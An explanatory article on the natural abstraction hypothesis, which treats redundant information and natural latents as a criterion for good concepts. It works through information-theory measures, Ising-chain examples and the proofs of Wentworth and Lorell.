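# Redundancy of information across the parts of a system as a criterion for natural abstraction

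## The idea that concepts track information found in many places

An abstraction, such as "pencil" or "temperature", is a description that leaves out nearly all the detail of a thing and still allows useful predictions about it. There are vastly more ways to leave out detail than concepts people use, and most of them would be worthless, so a theory of abstraction has to explain what distinguishes the good ones. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, proposed in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (February 2022) that a good abstraction is information that turns up in many separate places.

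His first example is the pencil. Someone who does not know that pencils usually consist of wood around a graphite core could learn this almost equally well from pencils in a desk drawer in Lisbon or in a school in Osaka. They could then apply the fact to the next pencil they see without cutting it open.

The other example is a gear turning in a gearbox. The gear contains an enormous number of atoms, all moving randomly, but every patch of its metal turns with the rest. One can find the rotation speed of the whole gear from any patch by averaging the velocities of its atoms around the axle, which mostly cancels their random motion, and dividing by the patch's distance from the axle. One can then use the rotation speed to predict how fast any other patch is moving.

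The claim about "any patch" holds only for patches with far more than the "hundred-ish atoms" that Wentworth's post imagines. In steel at room temperature, heat gives each atom a random velocity of roughly 200 metres per second along any given direction, and averaging over a hundred atoms only reduces that to about 20. The rim of a gear with a radius of five centimetres, turning at 1,000 revolutions per minute, moves at about 5 metres per second, so a single snapshot of such a patch would reveal very little about the rotation. A cube of steel a thousandth of a millimetre across is still far too small to see, but it holds more than 80 billion atoms. Averaging over them reduces the random velocity to less than a millimetre per second, so the example works for a patch of that size.

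In both examples, the information can be learned from many places and used to make predictions in many places. The patches agree because they belong to one object and the metal is stiff, whereas pencils are separate objects that agree because manufacturers follow similar designs. The pencil example is also looser, since one pencil shows only what that pencil consists of, and it takes a handful to establish what pencils are usually like.

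Information is redundant only within limits, and those limits help distinguish good abstractions from bad ones. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth describes information about a gear's rotation speed as localised to the gear, since the metal carries it and a person standing outside the gearbox does not. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentions an object that philosophers sometimes discuss, made up of a random bit of Jupiter, a random bit of Mars and a random bit of somebody's hat. Examining the bit of hat reveals nothing about the bit of Jupiter beyond what is true of matter in general. This object is therefore a bad abstraction by the redundancy test, which seems right.

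### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The proposal is part of a larger programme that Wentworth had set out in April 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. Under the hypothesis, these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones.

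Such a summary can be very small. The water bottle beside Wentworth during the AXRP interview contained roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Wentworth became interested in this through AI alignment. People care about trees, cars and other people, and specifying what they want from a machine would be much easier if its concepts matched theirs.

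The natural abstraction hypothesis needs a test for which concepts are natural, and the test can't depend on what a particular observer wants. Otherwise, it couldn't explain why observers with different wants end up with the same concepts. Redundancy is meant to provide such a test. For example, whether every patch of a gear reveals its rotation speed is the same for a mechanic and a passer-by, because it is a fact about the gear.

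*Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024), a later account of the same programme, argues from language that concepts must track repeated information. People agree on what "dog" means although they have seen different dogs. There are 2^(2^8000000) possible rules for sorting one-megabyte images into "dog" and "not dog", so finding the right one by brute force would take around 2^8000000 labelled examples. People need between one and five. Nearly all the learning must therefore happen before anybody says the word, as each person notices patterns that recur from sample to sample and that other people, looking at other samples, also notice. The post compares choosing concepts to taking books off a shelf "where the environment (not the agent) is the librarian".

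This is a fairly convincing argument that shared words need redundant information, but a weaker account of the speed of learning. One reader of the post pointed out that a person who learns "dog" from five examples already has concepts for animals, heads, legs and eyes, which cover most of the information. Those earlier concepts also need an explanation, and redundancy may provide it, but the huge number overstates how much the person has to learn from the five examples.

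Another reader objected that the theory leaves out usefulness. Gears are useful because pressing on one tooth turns the whole gear, which is related to the fact that one patch reveals the motion of the others, but not the same. Likewise, the sound of the word "stop" matters because of what people do when they hear it. Perhaps redundancy determines which concepts are available, and a person's interests determine which of them that person learns. That would be enough for the hypothesis, which does not require everybody to use every natural concept.

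It is harder to say in what sense the test refers to the world at all. The precise definition of redundancy uses probabilities, which usually express somebody's uncertainty. A reader of the 2022 post worried that if the randomness lies in the observer's knowledge, the resulting abstractions depend on the observer as well. Replying to a different comment, Wentworth said that one can think of everything he does as taking place in a "God's eye" model, with actual observers to be added later. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) explicitly assumes that its two observers already make the same predictions about the observable parts of the world and agree on how to divide it into parts. So the test is independent of an observer's goals only once the observers share beliefs about what they will see.

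Within those limits, a concept can change only when the world or the evidence about it changes. *a visual guide to natural latents* illustrates this with a field of red tulips and taller, yellow sunflowers, where height and colour each reveal the species. Painting all the tulips blue would force a change in the description of a tulip, but merely deciding to look at the flowers differently would not.

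### How Wentworth arrived at it

Wentworth says he first noticed that an earlier result of his, *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), which concerns the information that survives over long distances, required redundancy. He then worked out a way to detect redundant information by repeatedly redrawing one part of a system at random. Only afterwards did he arrive at the intuition that abstraction is redundancy, though the 2022 post opens with the example of pencils. He regards it as strong evidence that he is on the right track when different intuitive formulations of an idea turn out to be basically equivalent.

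The agreement between the two definitions would be stronger evidence if people had reached them independently, but Wentworth developed the second from the first, so some agreement was to be expected. The examples don't favour either definition, so anything redundancy adds has to come from the mathematics. The gear already appears in the 2021 statement of the hypothesis, as an object whose effect on the rest of the gearbox depends only on its rotation angle. A pencil and "gears-level models" both appear in the slides of Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, where the subject is information that matters far away.

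### Some vocabulary, with coins

The mathematics uses a few terms from probability and information theory, and an example with a coin and a slip of paper introduces most of them. Somebody tosses a fair coin and writes the result, H or T, on the slip.

A *chunk* is one of the parts we divide a system into, treated as a variable with an uncertain value. The coin is one chunk, X₁, and the slip is another, X₂. In the gear, each patch of metal is a chunk.

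*Entropy*, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, the toss of a two-headed coin has zero, and the toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average entropy left in X after learning Y. An accurate slip removes all uncertainty about the coin, so the mutual information is one bit. It drops to about 0.53 bits if the writer makes a mistake one time in ten, and to zero if the slip records an unrelated toss.

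Mutual information is symmetric, so the coin gives exactly as many bits about the slip as the slip gives about the coin. Likewise, a patch gives as many bits about the rotation speed as the speed gives about the patch. This connects the two halves of Wentworth's proposal, because the patches we can learn the speed from are the same ones the speed helps us predict. The prediction is only partial, because a patch has far more entropy than the rotation speed, and knowing the speed doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how the patch's atoms rattle.

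Two bent coins that look alike can illustrate *conditional independence*. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If you pick one at random and toss it twice, a head on the first toss raises the chance of a head on the second from 50% to 82%, because it suggests that you picked the coin that favours heads. If you already know which coin you picked, the result of the first toss does not change the chance of a head on the second. The two tosses are therefore conditionally independent given the identity of the coin.

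The coin's identity is an example of a *latent*, written Λ, which is a variable added to a model of the chunks to describe them better. A latent is defined by its probability distribution given the chunks. For example, the probability that this is the heads-favouring coin is 90% after one head and about 99% after two.

A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates one part of a system from the rest, so that all influence between them passes through it. Suppose the coin lies in a closed room, the slip comes out under the door, and people outside copy it. The slip is then a Markov blanket between the coin and the copies, and anyone who has read it would learn nothing more about the copies by looking at the coin. *The Telephone Theorem* gives the physical example of a box that someone closes and later opens, whose inside can interact with the outside only through the walls, or through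 its state at the closing and the opening.

In these terms, the gear's rotation speed is a latent Λ over the patches X₁, …, Xₙ. If one rounds the speed to a fixed precision, the leftover entropy H(Λ|Xᵢ) is close to zero for every large enough patch.

### Three open questions

Redundancy could mean that any single chunk is enough to recover the information, as with the gear, or only that no single chunk is needed to recover it, as with the pencils. It also has to mean more than that the chunks are correlated.

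Physics may guarantee this redundancy. The 2022 post concludes that the basic claim about small summaries is "probably true" in a world with local laws, where things directly affect only their neighbours. If the argument has a gap, however, redundancy is an extra assumption that researchers have to check case by case. *The Plan*, in its 2025 update, proposes checking the mathematics on ordinary physical systems.

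Information about a quantity can be found in many parts of a system even if people have no need for a concept of that quantity. If a gear is evenly warm, a patch large enough to reveal the gear's rotation speed is also large enough to give a fair estimate of its temperature. The same patch therefore gives an estimate of the speed multiplied by the temperature. This product can be estimated from patches all over the gear, but mechanics have not needed a word for it.

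## Redundancy compared with correlation

Two chunks can be strongly correlated without sharing any information that a person could work out with certainty from either one alone. Suppose the writer makes a mistake one time in ten when recording the coin toss on the slip of paper. Reading the slip still removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the coin. But if one person saw only the coin and another saw only the slip, they could not work out anything about the toss that they would be certain to agree on.

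Suppose eight trains leave in a day, and two strangers hold tickets for the same one, with random seats in different carriages. Both tickets show the departure time, which takes three bits to specify if all eight trains are equally likely. Either stranger can read those three bits from their own ticket alone, and nothing else on it helps to predict the other ticket.

### Three measures of what two variables share

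Information theory has three measures of what two variables X and Y have in common. They are equal for the tickets but all different for the coin and the slip.

Mutual information is the most familiar. It is an amount, and it doesn't identify any variable that both X and Y contain.

In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much two people could agree on if one saw only X, the other saw only Y, and they could not talk. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, write the answer as

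C_GK(X;Y) = max H(f(X)), over all functions f and g such that f(X) = g(Y) with probability 1.

Each person applies a rule to what they see, and the two results must always match. The *common part* of X and Y is the highest-entropy variable they can produce this way, and its entropy is the Gács–Körner common information. In the ticket example, both people read the departure time.

Two years later, Aaron Wyner looked for the simplest variable that fully explains why X and Y are correlated. His common information is

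C_W(X;Y) = min I(X,Y;W), over all variables W given which X and Y are independent.

A latent is a *mediator* if the chunks are independent given it, so Wyner's quantity is the information that the simplest mediator carries about the pair. Suppose two people in separate rooms want to produce a long series of pairs that behave like X and Y, one making the Xs and the other the Ys. If each has unlimited private randomness, Wyner's quantity is also the number of random bits per pair they need to share.

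These quantities always satisfy C_GK ≤ I ≤ C_W. To see the first inequality, let U be the common part. U is a function of X, so I(X;Y) = I(X,U;Y), which splits into I(U;Y) + I(X;Y|U). The first term equals H(U), because Y determines U, and the second can't be negative. Mutual information is therefore the entropy of the common part plus any correlation that remains once the common part is known.

The second inequality follows in two steps. All the dependence between X and Y goes through W, so X can't carry more information about Y than about W. X and Y together carry at least as much information about W as X alone. Hence I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;W) ≤ I(X,Y;W).

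Yu and Tan also prove that if either inequality holds with equality, both do, and that this happens exactly when the common part is a mediator. The tickets meet this condition because, once the departure time is known, one seat gives no information about the other, so all three measures equal three bits.

Redundancy corresponds to the Gács–Körner measure. An exact *redund* is a latent Λ that any one chunk determines exactly. For two chunks, f(X) = Λ = g(Y), the condition Gács and Körner imposed. Every exact redund is therefore either the common part or a coarser version of it, such as whether the train leaves before noon. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* derives the same equation differently. If one keeps discarding the value of one variable and redrawing it given the other, the only information that survives indefinitely is a value f(X) that always equals g(Y).

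### A coin and an unreliable record

Let X be the result of a fair coin toss and Y a record of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Both are heads with probability 0.45, both are tails with probability 0.45, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.05.

Seeing the coin reduces uncertainty about the record from one bit to 0.469 bits, so their mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

To find the common part, suppose one person applies a rule f to the coin, another applies a rule g to the record, and their results always match. The record can be H when the coin is heads, so f(heads) = g(H). The record can also be H when the coin is tails, because the writer sometimes makes a mistake, so f(tails) = g(H). The first person therefore gets the same result whatever the coin shows, so that result contains no information and the Gács–Körner common information is zero.

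This argument works for any two variables if every pair of values has a probability above zero, however small. A diagram can show the general case, with the values of X on the left, the values of Y on the right, and a line between any two that can occur together. The rules have to give the same answer at both ends of every line, and so at all points connected by a path of lines. The two people can therefore agree only on which connected piece of the diagram they are in. The diagram for the tickets has eight separate pieces, one for each train, while the diagram for the coin and its record has one.

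The common part can vanish even when most pairs of values are impossible. Suppose two people each read a digital thermometer, and their readings never differ by more than one degree. When the second thermometer reads 21, the first could read 20 or 21, so to be sure of agreeing with the second person, the first must give the same answer for both readings. The same reasoning applies to 21 and 22, and so on along the whole scale. There is therefore no question about the temperature, even whether it is above freezing, that the two people are certain to answer alike.

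For Wyner's quantity, one possible mediator is the coin itself, which carries one bit. Wyner found a slightly cheaper one. Let W be a hidden fair bit, and let the coin and the record both be unreliable copies of it, each independently wrong with probability a = (1 − √0.8)/2, or about 0.053. The copies differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2a(1 − a) = 0.1, as required. The two copies have a joint entropy of 1.469 bits. Given W, each has an entropy of 0.298 bits, so

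I(X,Y;W) = 1.469 − 0.298 − 0.298 ≈ 0.87 bits.

Wyner proved that no other mediator does better. But this hidden bit is not an exact redund, because someone who sees only the coin would guess it wrong about one time in twenty.

The three measures behave very differently as the record becomes less reliable:

| Chance that the record is wrong | Gács–Körner (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Wyner (bits) |
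|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.189 | 0.610 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One mistake in 200 destroys the common part, while the other two measures hardly change. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) describes Gács–Körner common information as discontinuous in the probabilities and Wyner's as uniformly continuous. The post *two classical answers to what do two variables share*, which is about natural latents (latents that are both mediators and redunds), concludes that a theory of shared concepts has to work with approximations because noise is everywhere.

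### Whether a little tolerance would help

The sudden drop to zero looks like an artefact of demanding certainty, so suppose the two people may occasionally disagree. One has a list of a million coin tosses, and the other has the unreliable record of all of them. The lists have about 531,000 bits of mutual information, so it seems that the two people should be able to extract at least a few thousand bits that almost always match.

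Gács and Körner proved that this fails in the long run. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) states the result for a variable that each list almost determines. The entropy per toss of any such variable shrinks to zero as the lists grow and the permitted uncertainty per toss shrinks to zero, unless the table of joint probabilities splits into separate blocks, as it does for the tickets.

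The two people can't reliably agree on even a single fair yes-or-no answer. For one toss and its record, the highest correlation between any function of the coin and any function of the record is 0.8, and more independent tosses don't raise it. Two fair yes-or-no answers with a correlation of 0.8 agree 90% of the time. They can achieve this by each reporting the first entry on their list, and no other rule does better. If they both report whether heads are in the majority, they agree only about 80% of the time.

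Averaging works much better for the gear than for the lists. The atoms in a patch of the gear all take part in the same rotation, so a larger patch gives a more accurate estimate of one number. Each entry in a list concerns a different coin, so there is no single number for the average to approach. The gear also fails the exact test, since heat could in principle give a patch of metal any average velocity. A usable definition of redundancy must therefore tolerate small errors. The gear meets such a definition, but the lists still do not.

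Redundancy also differs from very strong correlation. If each train ticket came with its own thousand pages of random digits, the departure time would be a tiny fraction of the printed text, but either stranger could still read the time exactly. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) describes a practical problem of this kind, in which two mobile phone masts both receive faint signals from users near the boundary between their areas, underneath much stronger signals from users close to each mast. The shared signals are a small part of what each mast receives, so a method that looks for the strongest signals would discard them.

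The opposite case, correlation without redundancy, is more common. Karakasis and Saad note that the Gács–Körner quantity vanishes for most distributions of practical interest. For normally distributed variables, the common part is zero unless they are perfectly correlated. The heights of fathers and their adult sons, for example, are roughly normal with a correlation of about 0.5, which gives about 0.21 bits of mutual information and 0.79 bits of Wyner common information. Genes and diet help explain the correlation, but no piece of information in one height can be read exactly from the other.

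### From neighbours to a whole system

With more than two chunks, neighbouring chunks can also be correlated without any information being redundant across all of them. On a long street, say, a fence of random colour stands between each house and the next, and each owner sees only the two fences beside their own house. Any two neighbours can agree exactly on the colour of the fence between them, so each pair of neighbours has a common part. Owners two doors apart have no fence in common and can agree on nothing.

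Every pair of neighbours on this street has redundant information, but the street as a whole has none. Adding chunks can never increase Gács–Körner common information, as *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) points out, because the shared variable must be computable from each new chunk too. Wyner common information can't fall as chunks are added, because the mediator must account for more correlations.

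The one-dimensional Ising model, a standard model in physics, has the same structure with some noise. It is a row of tiny magnets, or spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Two adjacent spins have an energy of −J if they point the same way and +J if they don't, so they tend to line up. Heat disturbs this alignment, and how strongly the spins line up depends on the ratio J/kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose the temperature is fixed and known, with J/kT = 1 and no outside magnetic field.

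Each spin then agrees with the next with probability e/(e + e⁻¹), or about 88%. The chain is therefore a series of unreliable copies, each made from the one before with an error rate of about 12%, close to the 10% for the coin and its record. The correlation between neighbours is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, which is tanh(1).

Correlations multiply along the chain. The lecture notes *Solution of the 1-Dimensional Ising Model* derive the general formula, in which the correlation between spins r places apart is tanh(J/kT) to the power r:

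| Distance | Correlation | Chance that the spins agree | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 53% | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 50.2% | 0.00001 |

A spin is almost useless for guessing another spin ten sites away. Although each spin is strongly correlated with its neighbours, there is no fact about the whole chain that someone could read from every spin alone.

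Dividing the chain into blocks of a thousand spins doesn't change this. All influence between two adjacent blocks passes through the two spins where they meet, so the blocks have the same 0.47 bits of mutual information as two adjacent spins. Blocks separated by other blocks share practically none.

A small part of the chain reveals little about the average direction of all the spins, even though that average describes the whole chain. In a chain of a million spins, a block of a thousand accounts for only about a thousandth of the variance in the average, because the block contributes its own spins and reveals almost nothing about the rest. By contrast, a patch containing a thousandth of a gear's metal would reveal the rotation of the whole gear.

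At zero temperature, all the spins point the same way, so any one spin reveals the direction of all the others. At any higher temperature, a long enough chain loses this order. *Solution of the 1-Dimensional Ising Model* explains that each spin in the chain has only two neighbours, so when heat flips the one on its left, no other spin can pass on the order from further left.

The length at which a chain of spins stops being redundant depends on the temperature. At J/kT = 5, neighbouring spins disagree at only about one in 22,000 places. In a chain of a hundred spins, all the spins then point the same way more than 99% of the time, so any one of them reliably predicts the rest. A chain of a million spins at the same temperature has about 45 places where neighbours disagree, and a spin at one end gives almost no information about the spin at the other. The correlation between neighbours is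 the same in both chains, so measuring neighbouring pairs can't show which chain has redundant information.

Redundancy therefore requires more than a high correlation between chunks. Every chunk must contain the same information, which rules out the street of fences, where each pair of neighbours shares a different colour. The information must also be recoverable from each chunk alone. This rules out the hidden bit behind the coin and its record, as well as information available only from several chunks together, such as whether two independent coins match.

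## Natural latents and their redundancy condition

Two people can make the same predictions about a railway and still think about it in different terms. Suppose Alice identifies a train by its departure time, and Bob by the number on its engine and the name of its driver. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the problem that theories can agree on every testable prediction but have nothing in common in their internal structure. Alice therefore can't infer from Bob's correct predictions that he has her concept. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that Bob's latent contains hers, whatever his latent is. The same question arises for people from different cultures, for a human and an AI, and for scientists before and after a change of theory.

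### Mediation and redundancy

Their answer turns on natural latents, which are both mediators and redunds over the same chunks. For any number of chunks, the mediation condition is

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) × … × P(Xₙ|Λ).

For two chunks, the mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the bits of correlation that remain between them given Λ. The redundancy condition is that Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every chunk Xᵢ. The approximate version requires only that the leftover entropy H(Λ|Xᵢ) be at most some small ε for every chunk.

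Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A complete copy of all the chunks is a mediator, because conditioning on it leaves no correlation between them. A constant, such as the number 7, is a redund, because its value is known without looking at any chunk.

Satisfying both mediation and redundancy is much harder. For the two strangers' train tickets, the departure time is a natural latent. If Alice adds the first stranger's seat number to her latent, it still mediates, but the second stranger can't read that number from their own ticket, so with 64 seats in the carriage the redundancy error is six bits. If she instead keeps only whether the train leaves before noon, both strangers can work it out from their own tickets. But with four of the eight trains on each side of noon, two bits of correlation between the tickets remain unexplained.

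### Strong and weak redundancy

The condition above is *strong* redundancy, in which any one chunk is enough. Under *weak* redundancy, the chunks together are still enough when any one of them is left out. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* illustrates strong redundancy with a thermometer, which gives the same information about a bucket of water wherever one puts it. Its example of weak redundancy is a biased die, where 999 rolls reveal nearly as much about the bias as 1,000.

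In the March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell defined natural latents using weak redundancy. Their example was the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which one can still see if any one pixel is hidden. By September they had switched to strong redundancy, and their example was small patches of the photograph, any one of which reveals the colour. That works only if every patch includes some of the frame, since a patch of tyre or sky doesn't show the bicycle's colour.

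With two chunks, weak and strong redundancy are the same condition, because leaving out one chunk leaves only one. With more chunks, they can differ greatly. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* includes a test with 24 measurements of one quantity, each with random noise half as large as the quantity's typical variation. Together they give about 3.3 bits of information about the quantity. Any 23 of them give all but 0.03 bits of that, but a single measurement leaves out about 2.14 bits. The quantity is therefore weakly redundant to a good approximation, but not strongly redundant. Grouping the chunks into two or three large batches can often turn weak redundancy into strong redundancy.

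Noisy measurements could not fix that quantity exactly, however many there were, so the test used a looser kind of latent. In a *stochastic* natural latent, each chunk gives nearly all the information about Λ that the whole system gives, although the value of Λ may stay uncertain. In a *deterministic* one, each chunk nearly fixes the value. Suppose Alice tosses a coin in private and adds the result to the departure time. Her latent still passes the stochastic test because the tickets contain no information about the coin. It fails the deterministic test by one bit, which Bob cannot recover.

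The September paper uses the deterministic definition, which gives a simpler theorem. A first attempt failed to prove that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a comparable deterministic one does too. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* discusses the repaired result.

### A mediator determines every redund

The central theorem is that a mediator Λ over some chunks determines any redund Λ′ over the same chunks, even if the two latents are quite different.

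Bob's latent, the engine number and driver's name, explains why the two tickets match. Both tickets show the departure time, so if his latent didn't determine it, the tickets would still be correlated given the latent. His latent must therefore determine the departure time, even if he never thinks about trains that way.

For two chunks, a few steps prove the approximate version. The uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after learning Λ splits into a part that X₁ would remove and a part that it wouldn't:

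H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁).

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X₁), because knowing Λ as well can't increase the average uncertainty.

For the other term, note that Λ′ and X₂ together give at least as much information about X₁ as Λ′ does alone. Hence

I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X₂;X₁|Λ) = I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂).

The final term in this line is the amount by which X₁ reduces uncertainty about Λ′ for somebody who already knows Λ and X₂. It can't exceed the uncertainty that person started with, which is at most H(Λ′|X₂). Adding the pieces gives

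H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

The right-hand side is the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. If all three are zero, Λ determines Λ′ exactly.

The coin and its unreliable record show that no smaller bound holds in every case. Let Λ′ be the result of the toss, and let Λ be a constant. Since a constant accounts for none of the dependence between the coin and the record, the mediation error is their full mutual information, 0.531 bits. The redundancy error is zero for the coin and 0.469 bits for the record. These errors add up to a bound of exactly one bit, which equals the entropy of the toss.

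Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams instead. They start from a diagram in which Λ sits between X₁ and X₂, and attach one copy of Λ′ to each chunk. The two copies are then independent given Λ, which is possible only if Λ determines Λ′. Both proofs use only two chunks, so even in a system of a thousand chunks, a redund that can be recovered from each of two chunks separately is a function of every mediator.

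"Determines" here means that the leftover entropy is close to zero. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* warns that this may or may not imply other senses of the word, such as being able to guess the value with high probability. It does imply that one, because always guessing the most probable value is wrong with a probability of at most half the leftover entropy in bits. But a value that can be guessed with high probability can still have a lot of leftover entropy. If the guess is wrong one time in a thousand, and in those cases the value is a random message a million bits long, about 1,000 bits of entropy remain.

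Three facts about natural latents follow almost immediately:

- A natural latent is the smallest mediator. It is a redund, so every other mediator determines it and contains at least as much information.
- It is also the largest redund. It is a mediator, so it determines every other redund.
- It is unique up to relabelling. If two latents are both natural over the same chunks, each determines the other, in the way that "the 09:15" and "the third train of the day" pick out the same train.

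In the approximate case, each of two natural latents has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of entropy given the other, where ε_med is the mediation error and ε_red is the larger redundancy error.

Wentworth and Lorell also use these facts to suggest why different minds might form the same concepts. A system that predicts one thing from another through a narrow channel would benefit from the smallest mediator, while one that must work despite losing some of its inputs would benefit from the largest redund. This expectation about what learning favours seems plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

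### An example with 2,000 coin tosses

The paper works through a numerical example. Carol has a bent coin and thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes the median (in effect, whichever side came up more often), then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two batches are the chunks.

The coin's bias is an exact mediator because the batches are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is nearly a redund, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch usually has the same median. Given the second batch, the entropy of the first batch's median is 0.058 bits.

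Nearly all of this comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand tosses determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the median only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The prior probability of such a bias is 0.06, and the median is then uncertain by up to one bit, so the average uncertainty is roughly 0.06 bits. The two medians disagree in about 1.8% of cases.

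If we use 0.058 bits as the error for each batch, the theorem implies that the bias determines Carol's median to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the errors separately halves this to 0.058 bits, because the first batch's error is zero. The true figure is about 0.041 bits, so the bound is reasonably tight.

Neither variable in this example is a deterministic natural latent. The bias has endless decimal places that no batch of 1,000 tosses could reveal. The median is too coarse, because it accounts for only 0.94 bits of the about 3.9 bits of mutual information between the batches. If Carol sees 900 heads in the first batch, she should expect about 900 in the second, which is more specific than "mostly heads".

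### Why translation requires redundancy

The theorem answers Alice's original question. If her latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it as long as his is a mediator and they make the same predictions about the chunks, no matter how else their thinking differs.

Conversely, if Alice's latent is a mediator and she wants this guarantee for every mediator Bob might use, her latent has to be redundant. Bob could use X₁ as his latent. X₁ is a mediator because once it is known, it has no remaining uncertainty that could be correlated with X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition. The assumption that Alice's latent mediates is necessary because otherwise she could use a constant, which anybody can translate.

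This argument for redundancy does not depend on physics, so it needs no premise about gears, local laws or how often the world copies information. If Alice wants a concept that explains what two parts of the world have in common and can be translated into any other complete explanation, she has to use redundant information. Wentworth and Lorell apply this to science, arguing that a theorist who works with natural latents can be confident that any later theory that explains the same interactions will still be able to express them.

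However, the argument depends on allowing Bob a very odd latent. Using X₁ means explaining why two tickets match by memorising the first ticket, which few people would consider an explanation. If all observers used more sensible latents, Alice might have her guarantee without redundancy. For example, if everybody who watched Carol's coin thought in terms of its exact bias, Alice could safely do the same, although no batch of tosses reveals the bias exactly. A guarantee that covers all possible observers therefore requires redundancy, but translation between the observers who actually exist may require less.

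The argument also supports only weak redundancy, which is less than the gear has. With more than two chunks, X₁ alone usually fails to mediate because it does not explain the correlations among the others. In the March version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell let Bob use all the chunks except one, and those chunks always mediate. Alice's latent must then be recoverable from the remaining chunks whichever one is missing.

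On the street where each owner sees only the two fences beside their own house, the full list of fence colours is a mediator, since it determines what every owner sees. It is also weakly redundant, because if any one owner is away, the others can together still report every colour. The list therefore meets the March definition of a natural latent, and any observer who fully explains the correlations between the houses must know it. But the list gets longer as the street does, and no owner could recover more than two entries.

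So a latent can be translated between observers without being a summary or being available in many places. Strong redundancy across all the chunks excludes the list of colours and keeps the gear's rotation speed, but translation between observers who consider the whole street does not require strong redundancy. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a practical reason for preferring it, which is that it leads to much better error bounds.

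### When a natural latent exists

Not every system has a natural latent. For two chunks, redundancy requires a deterministic constraint f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), like the rule that both tickets show the same departure time. Mediation requires the chunks to be independent given the value that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) share. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if a constraint meets both requirements.

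A table of joint probabilities makes the condition visible. Suppose there are only two trains, each ticket is for a window or an aisle seat, and the two passengers are strangers:

| First ticket | 09:00 window | 09:00 aisle | 17:00 window | 17:00 aisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 window | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 09:00 aisle | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 17:00 window | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 17:00 aisle | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

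The columns are the possibilities for the second ticket. The table has two blocks with zeros everywhere else, and either passenger can tell which block they are in. Within a block, the first passenger's seat doesn't change the probabilities for the second passenger's seat. The block corresponds to the departure time, which is therefore a natural latent.

Now suppose the passengers are friends who like to sit together, so that nine times in ten one has a window seat and the other an aisle seat. The blocks remain, but the probabilities inside each become 0.025 each for two windows and two aisles, and 0.225 for each of the mixed pairs. The departure time is still the largest redund, but it no longer mediates, because 0.53 bits of correlation between the seats remain once the departure time is known, so no exact natural latent exists.

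These friends have no smallest mediator either. The departure time together with the first friend's seat type is a mediator, and so is the departure time together with the second friend's seat type. Neither mediator determines the other, and the only information that can be recovered with certainty from either one is the departure time, which is not enough to be a mediator by itself.

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* describes such cases as a trade-off. One can add information to a latent and reduce its mediation error without losing any redundancy, up to the entropy of the largest redund, which is one bit here. Beyond that point, explaining more of the correlation means including details that some chunk doesn't reveal. The trade-off ends at the mediator with the least entropy, and a natural latent exists when that mediator's entropy equals the largest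 redund's. The post also treats the mediator with the least entropy as one that every other mediator determines. That is correct only if a mediator determined by all the others exists, and for two chunks the translation argument shows that one exists exactly when a natural latent does.

Most pairs of dependent variables have no exact natural latent. If the variables are independent, a constant is one. As *two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out, an exact natural latent exists if and only if the three classical measures of shared information are equal, so the coin and its record don't have one.

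### When Alice and Bob do not quite agree

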